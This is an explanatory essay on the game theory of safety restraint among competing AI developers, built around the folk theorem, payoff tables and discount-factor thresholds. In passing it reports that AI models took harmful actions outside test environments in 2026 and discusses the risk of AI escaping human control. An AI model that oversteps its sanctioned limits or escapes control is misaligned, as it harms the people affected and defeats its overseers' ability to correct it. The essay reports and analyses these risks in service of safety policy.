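# When repeated competition can sustain safety restraint among rival AI developers: the folk-theorem conditions

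## What the folk theorem says about rivals who meet again and again

The folk theorem is a result in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose payoffs depend on what other people choose. It concerns rivals who face the same choice repeatedly. If they meet only once, each may do best by not cooperating. If they expect to keep meeting and care enough about the future, they can sustain an outcome they all prefer, without a court or regulator to enforce it. The theorem got its name because game theorists passed it around in the 1950s before anyone published it. Aumann (2005) summarized the idea in his Nobel lecture, *War and Peace*, by saying that "repetition acts as an enforcement mechanism".

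Economists mostly use the theorem to explain how companies keep prices high without agreeing to. The same reasoning applies to AI companies and safety. Restraint here means testing, safeguards, delay, or a slower pace that a developer could drop for a competitive gain. A rival that skips this effort may pull ahead. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He thought he would. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with this exchange. The folk theorem addresses what rivals can sustain without an enforceable agreement.

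### One meeting, then many

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose every quarter whether to exercise restraint or cut corners, which means dropping restraint while the rival may be keeping it. The table shows their payoffs for one quarter, with A's listed first. The figures are illustrative, not estimates.

| | B restrains | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 10, 10 | 2, 16 |
| A cuts corners | 16, 2 | 6, 6 |

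Game theorists label a firm's four possible payoffs T (16, when it alone cuts corners), R (10, when both restrain), P (6, when both cut corners) and S (2, when it alone restrains). A single round of these choices and payoffs is called the stage game. If B restrains, A earns 16 by cutting corners and 10 by restraining. If B cuts corners, A earns 6 by cutting corners and 2 by restraining. A therefore does better by cutting corners whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both cut corners and earn 6 each, although they would earn 10 each if both restrained. This pair of choices is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Any game in which T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma.

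In the repeated game, which older papers call a supergame, the same two firms play every quarter with no fixed last round, and each chooses based on what has happened so far. Each firm compares streams of payoffs using a discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that it puts on next quarter's payoff relative to this quarter's. This weight also reflects the chance that there is a next quarter. With a discount factor of 0.9, a payoff of 10 counts as 9 today if it arrives next quarter and as 8.1 if it arrives the quarter after that.

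Suppose both firms adopt a trigger strategy, in which each shows restraint until one cuts corners and then stops, in this case forever. A firm that keeps restraining gets 10 + 9 + 8.1 and so on, which sums to 100. A firm that cuts corners gets 16 today and 6 in every later quarter, which is worth another 54 today, for a total of 70. It gains 6 now but loses 36, in today's value, from later quarters. Neither firm wants to cut corners first, though a firm with a discount factor below 0.6 would.

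All this assumes that the firms would carry out the response. Aumann's lecture gives an example in which a player would not. Each year, Rowena decides whether she and Colin get 10 each, or she gets 100 and he gets 1. Colin can cancel the division, leaving both with nothing. Suppose he threatens to cancel every later division if she takes the 100 even once. If Rowena believes him, she shares evenly as long as she values a dollar next year at 90 cents or more today. But once she has taken the 100, carrying out the threat gives Colin 0 a year instead of 1. His threat is therefore not credible, even though it supports a Nash equilibrium.

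Game theorists therefore use a stricter standard, subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which no player gains by departing from their plan at any point, including after a breach. Sorin (2023), writing on Aumann's work, describes this as a credibility requirement, meaning that after any history of play, the punishment must itself be an equilibrium of the remaining game. The two developers' trigger strategy meets this standard because once each expects the other to cut corners from then on, neither can do better than to cut corners too.

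### The theorem and its versions

If the players are patient enough, an equilibrium can sustain any outcome that is possible in the stage game and gives every player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it.

The folk theorem applies to sets of payoffs that are both feasible and individually rational. A set of payoffs is feasible if the players can achieve it on average, either by repeating one combination of choices or by alternating between several. It is individually rational if each player gets more than its minmax payoff, which is the lowest payoff the others can force on a player who responds as well as it can. In the example, the worst B can do to A is cut corners, and A's best reply is to cut corners too, which yields 6. The same holds for B, so each firm's minmax payoff is 6. Every feasible average that gives both firms more than 6 therefore qualifies, including 10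 each and lopsided splits in which one firm gets nearly 13 and the other barely more than 6.

According to the folk theorem, for any feasible and individually rational payoffs, there is a threshold below 1 such that, whenever the players' discount factor exceeds it, the repeated game has an equilibrium in which the players' average payoffs are exactly those. (The average of a stream g₁, g₂, g₃, … is (1 − δ)(g₁ + δg₂ + δ²g₃ + …), where δ is the discount factor, so a constant 10 averages 10.) Versions of the theorem differ in how they define equilibrium and in which payoffs they cover.

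The unpublished result of the 1950s concerned Nash equilibria. In its short proof, everyone follows the plan, and if one player deviates, the others hold that player to its minmax payoff forever. Nash equilibrium doesn't require that the punishers would want to carry out the punishment, so an empty threat like Colin's is enough.

Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, used a milder response. After a breach, the players return to the Nash equilibrium of the stage game and stay there. Carrying this out requires no sacrifice, because each player is already making its best reply to the others. The result is narrower, since it covers only outcomes that every player prefers to that equilibrium. Friedman discussed only Nash equilibria, but Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, pointed out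 that his strategies also pass the stricter test of subgame perfection.

In 1976 Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and independently Ariel Rubinstein, showed that credible threats can sustain everything the original theorem covered if players do not discount the future at all. The others punish an offender just long enough to wipe out its gain. Anyone who fails to punish is then punished in the same way, as is anyone who fails to carry out that punishment, and so on. If players discount the future, these threats can stop being credible. When punishing hurts the punisher more than the victim, each further threat has to be harsher than the last, but lengthening a punishment adds little if the extra years are far off.

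Fudenberg and Maskin solved this problem. With two players, both respond to a breach by switching to their harshest actions for a set number of rounds, then return to the original plan. If either stops early, the count starts again. For three or more players, Fudenberg and Maskin added a condition called full dimensionality, which requires the set of possible payoffs to have as many dimensions as there are players. One player's payoff can then rise without everyone else's moving in lockstep, so the players can reward those who carried out a punishment without rewarding the one they punished. To show that the result can fail without this condition, they give a game in which three players always receive identical payoffs. However patient the players are, no credible plan holds their average payoff below 1/4, the payoff from one of the game's one-shot equilibria. Competing developers should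 meet the condition easily, because their profits come partly at one another's expense.

The refinements make no difference in the running example. The one-shot equilibrium and the minmax point both give each firm 6, so Friedman's reversion to the one-shot equilibrium is already the worst credible punishment either firm can impose. The refinements matter when a firm can make a rival worse off than ordinary competition would, as in a price war below cost.

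### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem establishes that restraint is possible but gives no reason to expect it. However patient two firms are, it is also a subgame-perfect equilibrium for both to cut corners every quarter, whatever has happened before, because neither gains by restraining alone.

The folk theorem supports unfair arrangements just as readily. Suppose A cuts corners every third quarter, B always restrains, and any departure from this plan ends restraint permanently. B averages about 7.3 a quarter, compared with 10 if both always restrained. Yet at a discount factor of 0.9, B never gains by leaving. The temptation is strongest in the quarter just before A's turn to cut corners, and even then staying is worth about 73 to B and leaving is worth 70. The theorem's conditions also cover only the players' payoffs, so a plan that enriches the players at everyone else's expense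 qualifies on the same terms as one that protects the public.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find the same ambiguity in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which models two profit-maximizing AI firms that each choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at its own fixed rate. Once the leading firm's capability runs ahead of safety, both firms face a growing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. At low risk, lasting restraint from an equal start is not an equilibrium of the kind they mainly study. At high risk, restraint is an equilibrium and all-out racing no longer is. In between, both are equilibria, so the payoffs alone don't determine which will occur, even though both firms would earn more from restraint across almost all of that range.

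"Close enough to 1" is also vague, and the threshold depends on the game. Rowena needs 0.9. In a prisoner's dilemma that Fudenberg and Maskin work through, mutual defection is the only equilibrium below 1/2, and many others appear as soon as 1/2 is reached.

### From high prices to safety effort

Economists have used the theorem mainly to study oligopoly, a market with only a few sellers. *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* proposes in its introduction that "Oligopoly may profitably be viewed as a supergame." Competition law usually bans explicit cartels, so firms that want to keep prices up cannot sign a contract and sue a firm that breaks it. Cooperating has to be in each firm's own interest. In what economists call tacit collusion, rivals keep to a jointly profitable outcome without an explicit agreement because each expects a breach to bring a response.

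*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, sets out the standard case. Two firms sell the same product at the same cost and split the profit while they both keep the price high. A firm that undercuts slightly takes the whole profit once, and then a price war eliminates both firms' profits. Keeping the price high is worthwhile if the discount factor is at least 1/2. The developers' problem has the same structure with different numbers, so decades of research on cartels are useful here, although safety effort differs from a price in important ways.

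First, most of the benefit of safety restraint goes to people other than the developers. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2007), in the published version of *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, define tacit collusion as raising prices or profits to the detriment of consumers. Firms are sure to prefer that to open competition because buyers bear the cost, whereas firms bear the cost of safety themselves. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argue that companies will tend to underinvest in preventing harm to people who are not their customers, because the companies do not bear the cost of that harm. The folk theorem counts only the players' own payoffs. If mutual restraint is worth a great deal to the world but less to the firms than mutual corner-cutting, a trigger strategy cannot sustain it, because a return to corner-cutting would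 not punish them. The payoffs of 10 and 6 in the example assume that firms prefer mutual restraint, which would have to be shown for real developers. One reason they might prefer it is the risk of a disaster that would ruin them too. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where racing is a credible response to a breach, permanent restraint from an equal start is sustainable exactly when it gives each firm at least as high a payoff as racing.

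Competition authorities study the conditions for collusion in order to break them. Ivaldi and colleagues cite the US government's practice of buying vaccines in bulk, which makes contracts larger and rarer and so raises the gain from undercutting and delays any retaliation. Someone who wants developers to keep up their restraint can use the same findings to identify which conditions to encourage.

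Safety effort is also harder to observe than prices, which customers and rivals can often read off a list. Much safety work happens inside the company, and Askell and colleagues doubt that buyers can judge how safe a complex model is. Ivaldi and colleagues thought collusion on research and development "very unlikely", because such work is hard to monitor, has uncertain results and takes a long time. This is a problem for applying the theory to AI, since slowing AI development means restraining research and development. But they were writing about ordinary industries, where a rival's research does not threaten to destroy the whole market.

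Finally, the contest may end. If both developers knew that the twentieth quarter was the last, each would cut corners in it because there would be no later cooperation to protect. Restraint in the nineteenth quarter would then bring no reward in the twentieth, so they would cut corners in the nineteenth too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier quarter. Fudenberg and Maskin note that constant defection is the only equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma when the end is fixed and known, although experiments and anecdote suggest that people often cooperate in long finite games. They also show that a small chance of facing an "irrational" opponent can be enough to restore cooperation when the game is long. An end that might come at any time is less of a problem, since it only lowers the discount factor. Askell and colleagues regard a definite finishing line in AI as speculative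 and think that development may be a perpetual race to stay ahead. It would be more troubling if cutting corners itself ended the contest, by giving one firm a lead so large that no rival could respond.

An arrangement among frontier developers, the companies training AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, therefore has to pass several tests if it is to hold without an outside enforcer:

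1. Do the firms themselves earn more when all restrain than when all cut corners, and how much does a firm gain by cutting corners alone?
2. Do they put enough weight on future payoffs for the later loss to outweigh that gain?
3. Can they see one another cutting corners, reliably and soon enough?
4. Would they carry out the threatened response when the time came?
5. How many firms have to hold back, and does the one most tempted to break ranks still prefer to stay?
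6. Could a single breach win a lead that settles the contest?
7. How would the firms arrive at restraint, out of all the outcomes the theorem allows, and does antitrust law leave them room to do so?

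## Writing down the game: what restraint costs and what cutting corners gains

Whether developers earn more when all restrain than when all cut corners depends on the safety practice in question. Safety practices differ widely in how much they cost and how much a rival gains by skipping them.

Safeguards can be cheap. Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that detect and block answers that could help someone make a biological weapon. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei put their cost at close to 5% of the total cost of running some models, so a rival that removes its classifiers saves roughly that much. He still feared a prisoner's dilemma, because nothing requires companies to keep their classifiers and some have never had any.

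Delaying a release costs weeks of sales, and customers who try a rival's newer model in the meantime may not come back. In 2026 the US government made Anthropic suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks and made OpenAI postpone the full rollout of GPT-5.6 (Fortune, 2026). Neither company chose this, so it doesn't count as restraint, but a voluntary delay would have the same kind of cost.

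Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, takes staff and computing power away from products. A rival that skips this research can keep both on its products, and may still benefit from the results once they are public. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic's plan includes other companies adopting published safety techniques.

A developer that limits its training pace risks falling behind its rivals. After their models took harmful actions outside test environments in the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that both still had to avoid slowing so much that customers left for a more capable model. A rival that trains through the pause gains a lead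 that it can carry into its next model. Two developers might therefore maintain their classifiers for years but fail to sustain a month-long pause.

### Where the four payoffs come from

The running example can represent any one of these practices. Suppose each firm earns 10 a quarter when both restrain. Cutting corners saves a firm 2 and, if the rival is restraining, takes 6 of business from the rival. It also damages public trust, and that damage costs each firm 2 if one cuts corners and 6 if both do. A firm that cuts corners alone then earns 10 + 2 + 6 − 2 = 16, and its rival earns 10 − 6 − 2 = 2. If both cut corners, each earns 10 + 2 − 6 = 6.

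These figures are invented, but breaking them down shows which assumptions matter. For a classifier, the saving and the business at stake might both be tiny. For training pace, the business at stake could be much larger than 6. The damage to trust matters most. If that damage reduced each firm's payoff by only 1 when both cut corners, each would earn 11, which is more than it would earn from mutual restraint. Game theorists call this a Deadlock, and a trigger strategy cannot sustain restraint in it.

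Deadlock is a real possibility, and *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses it as the stage game. A player earns 2.4 for being unsafe alone, 2 if both are unsafe, 1 if both are safe and 0.6 for being safe alone. These payoffs alone create no dilemma, because both players earn more when both are unsafe than when both are safe. But unsafe play also builds up a private risk of an accident for the player who chooses it, and mutual safety gives the higher expected total only once the maximum risk exceeds about 13%.

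### Adding a shared accident

Suppose that in any quarter when at least one firm cuts corners, each firm expects to lose a further L, which is the chance of a serious accident multiplied by the firm's loss if one happens. Only mutual restraint avoids this expected loss, so R stays at 10 while T, P and S each fall by L. The immediate gain from being the only firm to cut corners shrinks from 6 to 6 − L, and the gap between T and P stays at 10. The threshold discount factor, which the next section derives, is that gain divided by that gap, or (6 − L)/10.

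| L | T | R | P | S | Threshold | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0.6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 4 | 12 | 10 | 2 | −2 | 0.2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 8 | 8 | 10 | −2 | −6 | None | Stag hunt |

When L is above 6, a firm that expects its rival to restrain does best by restraining too, even in a single round. The game is then a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium, but so is mutual corner-cutting. At L = 8, a firm whose rival cuts corners gets −2 by doing the same and −6 by restraining. In a single round, it should restrain only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to restrain.

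The calculation assumes that a second corner-cutter adds nothing to the danger. Conitzer (2026) shows in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that this assumption can change which game the developers are playing. In his model, two players each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. Starting is worth 1 to the player who starts and causes expected damage r to both players. If the damage adds up when both start, both gain by going ahead at r = 1/4, they face a prisoner's dilemma at r = 3/4, and at r = 3/2 each does better to hold back whatever the other does. If two attempts are no riskier than one, because such systems either always end in disaster or never do, r = 3/2 gives a stag hunt instead. Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between these two extremes.

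In the running example, adding the losses together can produce yet another game. Suppose L is 5 and each firm loses 10 if both cut corners. A firm then gets 11 by cutting corners alone and 10 if both restrain. If its rival cuts corners, it gets −4 by joining in and −3 by restraining. Each firm wants to cut corners only if the other doesn't, as in the game of chicken. That weakens the trigger strategy, since a firm does worse by cutting corners in response to a breach than by restraining.

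### Whose loss, and in whose opinion

L includes only the loss the firm itself expects to bear. Suppose corner-cutting causes the world an expected harm of 100 a quarter, and each firm would bear 2 of it. Then L is 2, the threshold is 0.4, and the firms are still in a prisoner's dilemma, although the harm is far greater than anything they gain. Askell and colleagues point out that a company cannot lose more than it can pay, so it may give too little weight to the worst accidents. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to support if firms also counted losses to society. Liability law can make them count more of these losses. If it made each firm bear another 5 of the harm, L would rise to 7 and the prisoner's dilemma would become a stag hunt.

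An accident that killed everyone would kill the executives too, so less of that harm falls outside the firm. But this risk affects their choices only if they believe such an accident could happen. Amodei wrote that many of the companies regulation would cover do not believe AI systems could escape human control, or that AI will become powerful enough for this to matter.

Suppose developer A thinks L is 8 and developer B thinks it is 0. In a single round, B cuts corners whatever A does, and A, knowing this, does the same. With repeated play, restraint can survive, but only if B's discount factor is at least 0.6. Whether restraint holds depends on the less worried developer, so evidence that raises B's estimate of L does more to sustain it than evidence that raises A's.

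### The case that the race is a stag hunt

By the summer of 2026 the prisoner's dilemma had become the standard description of the AI race. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* called it "the classic prisoner's dilemma" while reporting on the employees' petition for a slowdown. In August *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, argued that this description was mistaken. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, had already argued that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish player.

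The essay compares two decisions about nuclear weapons. Building them can be a prisoner's dilemma, because an armed country can take from an unarmed one. Firing them at a country that can fire back is closer to a stag hunt. The essay treats building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, as more like firing. Each side either pauses or builds. If both build, each is equally likely to win the race. If the winner's AI stays under control, the winner gets W and the loser gets −W. With probability p, the winner loses control of its AI and both sides get −D. The table gives one side's payoffs, first in general and then with W = 1 and D = 9.

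| Chance of disaster | Builds alone (T) | Both pause (R) | Both build (P) | Pauses alone (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | (1 − p)W − pD | 0 | −pD | −(1 − p)W − pD |
| 5% | 0.5 | 0 | −0.45 | −1.4 |
| 20% | −1 | 0 | −1.8 | −2.6 |

At a 5% chance of disaster, this is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, building alone is worse than a mutual pause, so the game is a stag hunt. The crossover is at p = W/(W + D), which is 10% here. The essay responds to the commentator Hunter Ash, who had written that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". By this formula, the crossover is as high as 50% only if disaster is no worse than winning is good. If disaster is 99 times as bad as winning is good, the crossover is 1%.

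The algebra is right but less reassuring than the essay's title suggests, because each side applies its own p and its own ratio of D to W. The essay cites Amodei and Elon Musk as putting the risk at 10% or more. If D is nine times W, the crossover is 10%, so a rival who thinks the risk is 5% is still in a prisoner's dilemma.

Even if everyone agrees that the risk is high, mutual building remains an equilibrium. The essay accepts that verification and assurance are the hard part. Conitzer compares the situation to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. If one is going to light candles anyway, the other might as well enjoy some too. He suggests people could drift into this out of habit, because they had always lit small candles safely before large ones replaced them. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that in a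 large enough market, firms race to build artificial general intelligence even when achieving it has negative expected value.

The more serious limitation is that restraint is rarely a choice between building superintelligence and stopping. If skipping a test adds a tenth of a percentage point to p, and D is nine times W, then skipping it lowers the expected payoff of a firm that expects to win by about 1% of W. The firm still benefits if the shortcut brings in more than that. A developer that would never build alone at a 20% risk could therefore still take many such shortcuts. The prisoner's dilemma remains the better model for the small, repeated decisions that make up most safety work.

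Anthropic's change of policy fits either game. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It replaced that policy on 24 February 2026, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In the new document, as PC Gamer reported, Anthropic warned that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This amounts to saying that S is worse than P, which is true in both games. To tell the games apart, we would need to know whether a developer would show restraint if it were certain that its rivals would. Hassabis's answer in January came close to a yes, but he risked nothing by saying so in an interview.

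### Changing the payoffs

Askell and colleagues list five factors that make cooperation on safety more likely. One concerns what each developer expects the other developer to do, and the other four correspond to the four payoffs. The last column shows how changing each payoff by 1 affects the threshold of 0.6 in the running example.

| Factor | What changes | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each expects the other to restrain | 0.6 |
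| Shared upside | R rises | 0.5 |
| Low exposure | S rises | 0.6 |
| Low advantage | T falls | 0.56 |
| Shared downside | P falls | 0.55 |

Trust and low exposure don't change this threshold because it compares restraining with being the first to cut corners. They matter when a firm is unsure what its rival will do. In the stag hunt at L = 8, raising S by 1 lowers the confidence a firm needs in its rival's restraint from 67% to 60%. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, a firm does better by cutting corners whatever its rival does, so trust can't make restraint the better choice.

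Customers who pay more for safe products raise R and S, while regulators' fines and liability in court lower T and P. Askell and colleagues think these pressures are the most plausible reason drug companies, which also gain by reaching the market early, have not raced to the bottom on safety.

Amodei claims that competition can reward restraint, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* he says that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few have done this, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

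How much this helps depends on what staff and customers reward. If they value safety for its own sake, and this is worth 3 a quarter to any firm that restrains, R rises to 13 and the threshold falls to 0.3. If they only prefer the safer of two firms, neither firm gains when both restrain, so R stays at 10. A firm that cuts corners alone still loses 3, so T falls to 13 and the threshold to 0.43.

Amodei is describing his own company's strategy, and his evidence is mostly his experience of recruiting. He also calls the race to the bottom "very real". His account is most believable for practices that outsiders can see and rivals can easily copy. Even for these, he acknowledged in January that not every company had adopted classifiers against biological weapons. The evidence is weaker still for the pace of development, since Anthropic gave up its unilateral commitment to pause because rivals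 were pressing ahead.

### The model that started the literature

Much of the formal work on AI races builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e measures the enmity between teams.

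If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and the highest enmity the paper considers (e = 1), each chooses 0.5 and the probability of disaster is one half. Halving the enmity is enough to make both choose full safety. A larger μ also reduces the risk, because it makes capability matter more relative to skimping on safety.

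The paper finds, surprisingly, that information can increase the risk of disaster. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, the risk is zero when nobody knows any capabilities. It rises to a third when each team knows only its own capability, and to about 42% when each knows both, because a leader who can see a rival close behind has a reason to skimp on safety.

This information is about capability, but a trigger strategy depends on information about conduct, so the result does not show that developers should hide their safety work from one another. In the model, only the winner's safety level matters, which fits poorly with 2026, when models caused harm during tests while several companies were still competing. The model's largest omission is time, since each team chooses once and the race ends with the first AI. No team can respond to another's corner-cutting, and none has future profits to lose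 by starting it.

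## Working out how patient the firms must be

The prospect of losing later profits deters a developer from cutting corners only if the developer gives those profits enough weight. The threshold discount factor is the smallest weight sufficient to deter it.

### Deriving the threshold

Suppose both firms use the permanent trigger strategy. A firm with discount factor δ that restrains forever earns R every quarter, which is worth

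R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

A firm that cuts corners now earns T this quarter and P in every later one, which is worth

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ).

Restraint is at least as good if R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives

R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP.

The right-hand side equals T − δ(T − P), so the condition becomes δ(T − P) ≥ T − R, or

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

In the running example, the minimum discount factor is (16 − 10)/(16 − 6) = 0.6. Postponing the breach doesn't help, because the firm will face the same comparison next quarter.

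The numerator, T − R, is the immediate gain of 6. The denominator is that gain plus R − P, the 4 that the firm loses in each later quarter. Equivalently, the gain must be no larger than the quarterly loss multiplied by δ/(1 − δ), the combined weight of all later quarters. At a discount factor of 0.9, the later quarters together count as much as nine current quarters, so the firm compares a loss of 36 with a gain of 6. At 0.6, they count as much as one and a half, so the loss and the gain are both 6.

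If the discount factor is below 0.6, no threat can sustain mutual restraint in the example, because neither firm can push the other's payoff below 6. The firms could still take turns, with one restraining while the other cuts corners. The firm whose turn it is to restrain gets 2 now and 16 next quarter, compared with 6 and 6 if it quits. It stays if 2 + 16δ ≥ 6 + 6δ, which requires a discount factor of at least 0.4. Ivaldi and colleagues make a similar point about prices. Their simplest case has a single cutoff between full collusion and none, but more generally, moderately patient firms can sustain partial collusion.

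### What goes into the discount factor

Three things determine the weight a firm puts on next quarter: its cost of capital r, the chance h that the contest ends or the firm drops out before then, and the rate g at which the market grows. With all three measured per quarter,

δ = (1 − h)(1 + g)/(1 + r).

A cost of capital of 10% a year is about 2.4% a quarter, which by itself gives a discount factor of 1/1.024, or 0.976. If the contest also has an 8% chance of ending each quarter, and there is no growth, the discount factor is 0.976 × 0.92 = 0.898. The running example rounds this to 0.9.

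Impatience alone would prevent restraint only if the contest had a very high chance of ending each quarter. For the discount factor to fall below 0.6, 0.976 × (1 − h) must be less than 0.6, so h must be above about 38.5% a quarter. A firm that put h at 38.5% would think the contest 86% likely to end within a year.

Growth, by contrast, makes firms act as if they were more patient. Ivaldi and colleagues show that if profits grow at a rate g, firms behave as though their discount factor were (1 + g) times as large, because today's gain is small compared with tomorrow's profits. Growth of 5% a quarter would raise 0.898 to 0.943. But their result assumes a fixed number of firms, and growing markets attract newcomers. If a newcomer forced both developers back to a payoff of 6 in half of all later quarters, a breach would reduce later payoffs by an average of 2 per quarter instead of 4, and the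 threshold would rise to 0.75.

Temporary booms also make restraint harder to sustain, because the temptation rises with this quarter's stakes while the punishment depends on later ones. Suppose a new kind of product multiplies all four payoffs for one quarter only. The gain from a breach is then 6 times the multiplier, while the later loss stays at 36, so restraint breaks down once that quarter's stakes are more than six times normal. In Ivaldi and colleagues' analysis of regular business cycles, collusion is hardest to sustain at the peak, when firms know that a downturn is coming.

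All these figures assume that both firms' payoffs stop when the contest ends, whatever either firm did before. A disaster that shut down both developers would fit this assumption. If the firm that was ahead at the end won a prize instead, a higher chance of ending would itself make cutting corners more attractive, and the 38.5% limit would be too high.

### Known and unknown endings

If the firms know which quarter will be the last, they have no reason to show restraint in it, which removes the reason for restraint in the quarter before, and so on back to the first. If the competition instead has a constant 8% chance of ending each quarter, this reasoning has no known last quarter to start from, and the firms expect the same future however long they have already been competing.

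An uncertain end date is not enough to sustain restraint. Suppose both developers are sure that the contest will end in 2027 and think each quarter is equally likely to be the last. If the contest reaches the fourth quarter, they know it will end then, so restraint fails in that quarter and, by backward induction, in the earlier ones. Now suppose they think there is a 10% chance that the contest survives 2027 and then continues at the usual discount factor of 0.9. The table compares the two beliefs, using the same cost of capital as before and an immediate gain of 6 from a breach.

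| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending chance, if sure to end in 2027 | 25% | 33% | 50% | 100% |
| Later loss from a breach | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ending chance, if 90% likely to end in 2027 | 22.5% | 29% | 41% | 69% |
| Later loss from a breach | 10.0 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 12.0 |

With that 10% doubt, restraint can hold all year, even though the chance of the competition ending rises above 38.5% in the second half. The 38.5% limit assumes that this chance stays constant. A firm can keep up its restraint through a brief rise if it expects the competition to continue long afterward.

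Cooperation can also fail when the contest might go on forever. In *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, Benoît and Krishna (1998) let the chance of continuing fall gradually towards 1/2 without ever reaching it. Their prisoner's dilemma has T = 5, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −3, so its threshold is 0.6, as in the running example. Once the chance of continuing drops permanently below 0.6, cooperation becomes impossible, and it unravels back to the first round. If T is 4 instead, the threshold is 0.5, the chance of continuing never falls that low, and cooperation can survive. In the running example, taking turns remains possible down to 0.4, so cooperation would unravel completely only if the chance of ending rose permanently above about 59% a quarter.

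Benoît and Krishna conclude that whether a game is finite or infinite matters less than whether its final stage leaves players something to threaten each other with. They also reject the economist Ariel Rubinstein's suggestion that people treat even short games with a known end as endless. They find it "rather curious" that rational players would see twenty rounds as infinitely many.

Cooperation can survive a known last round in some games. Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved a folk theorem for games that have a fixed last round but are long enough. Under weak conditions, credible plans can come as close as desired to any feasible and individually rational average payoff. The ordinary prisoner's dilemma fails those conditions because it has only one equilibrium, so players cannot punish an earlier breach by switching to a worse equilibrium in the last round. They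 can in a stag hunt, which has both a good and a bad equilibrium. Suppose AI becomes so dangerous by the last quarter that the expected accident loss L is 8, which makes that quarter a stag hunt paying each firm 10 for mutual restraint and −2 for mutual corner-cutting. The firms can plan to restrain in the last quarter if nobody has cut corners before, and to cut corners otherwise. A firm that breaches one quarter earlier then gains 6 but loses 12 in the last quarter, a loss worth 10.8 at a discount factor of 0.9. Rising danger could therefore protect restraint in the earlier quarters, provided both firms recognise the danger.

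Reputation is another exception. *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982) shows that players may cooperate despite a known end because they are unsure of one another's options, motives or behaviour. In the running example, suppose the contest lasts exactly 20 quarters and, for simplicity, the firms don't discount future payoffs. A thinks B may be a committed firm, one that shows restraint, even in the last quarter, until A cuts corners. If B isn't committed, A expects it to cut corners from the start.

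If A cuts corners from the start, it gets 130 in total from a committed B and 120 from an ordinary one. If A restrains until B cuts corners or the final quarter arrives, it gets 206 from a committed B and 116 from an ordinary one. Restraint therefore loses A 4 if B is ordinary and gains it 76 if B is committed, so it is worth trying if A thinks B is at least 5% likely to be committed. An ordinary B then has a reason to imitate a committed one, at least for a while.

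### Turning forecasts into discount factors

Developers' discount factors depend heavily on when they expect AI to take over AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will arrive, which is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. All the forecasters, who work at the AI Futures Project, now think this will probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, even the one who expected it soonest gave only a 50% chance of it happening before 2029. They changed their minds mainly because METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate.

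To use such forecasts here, suppose that the contest ends when this AI arrives. It might not, in which case the figures below make the developers look too impatient. If a forecaster gives a probability q that the end will come within n quarters, the constant ending chance per quarter is

h = 1 − (1 − q)^(1/n).

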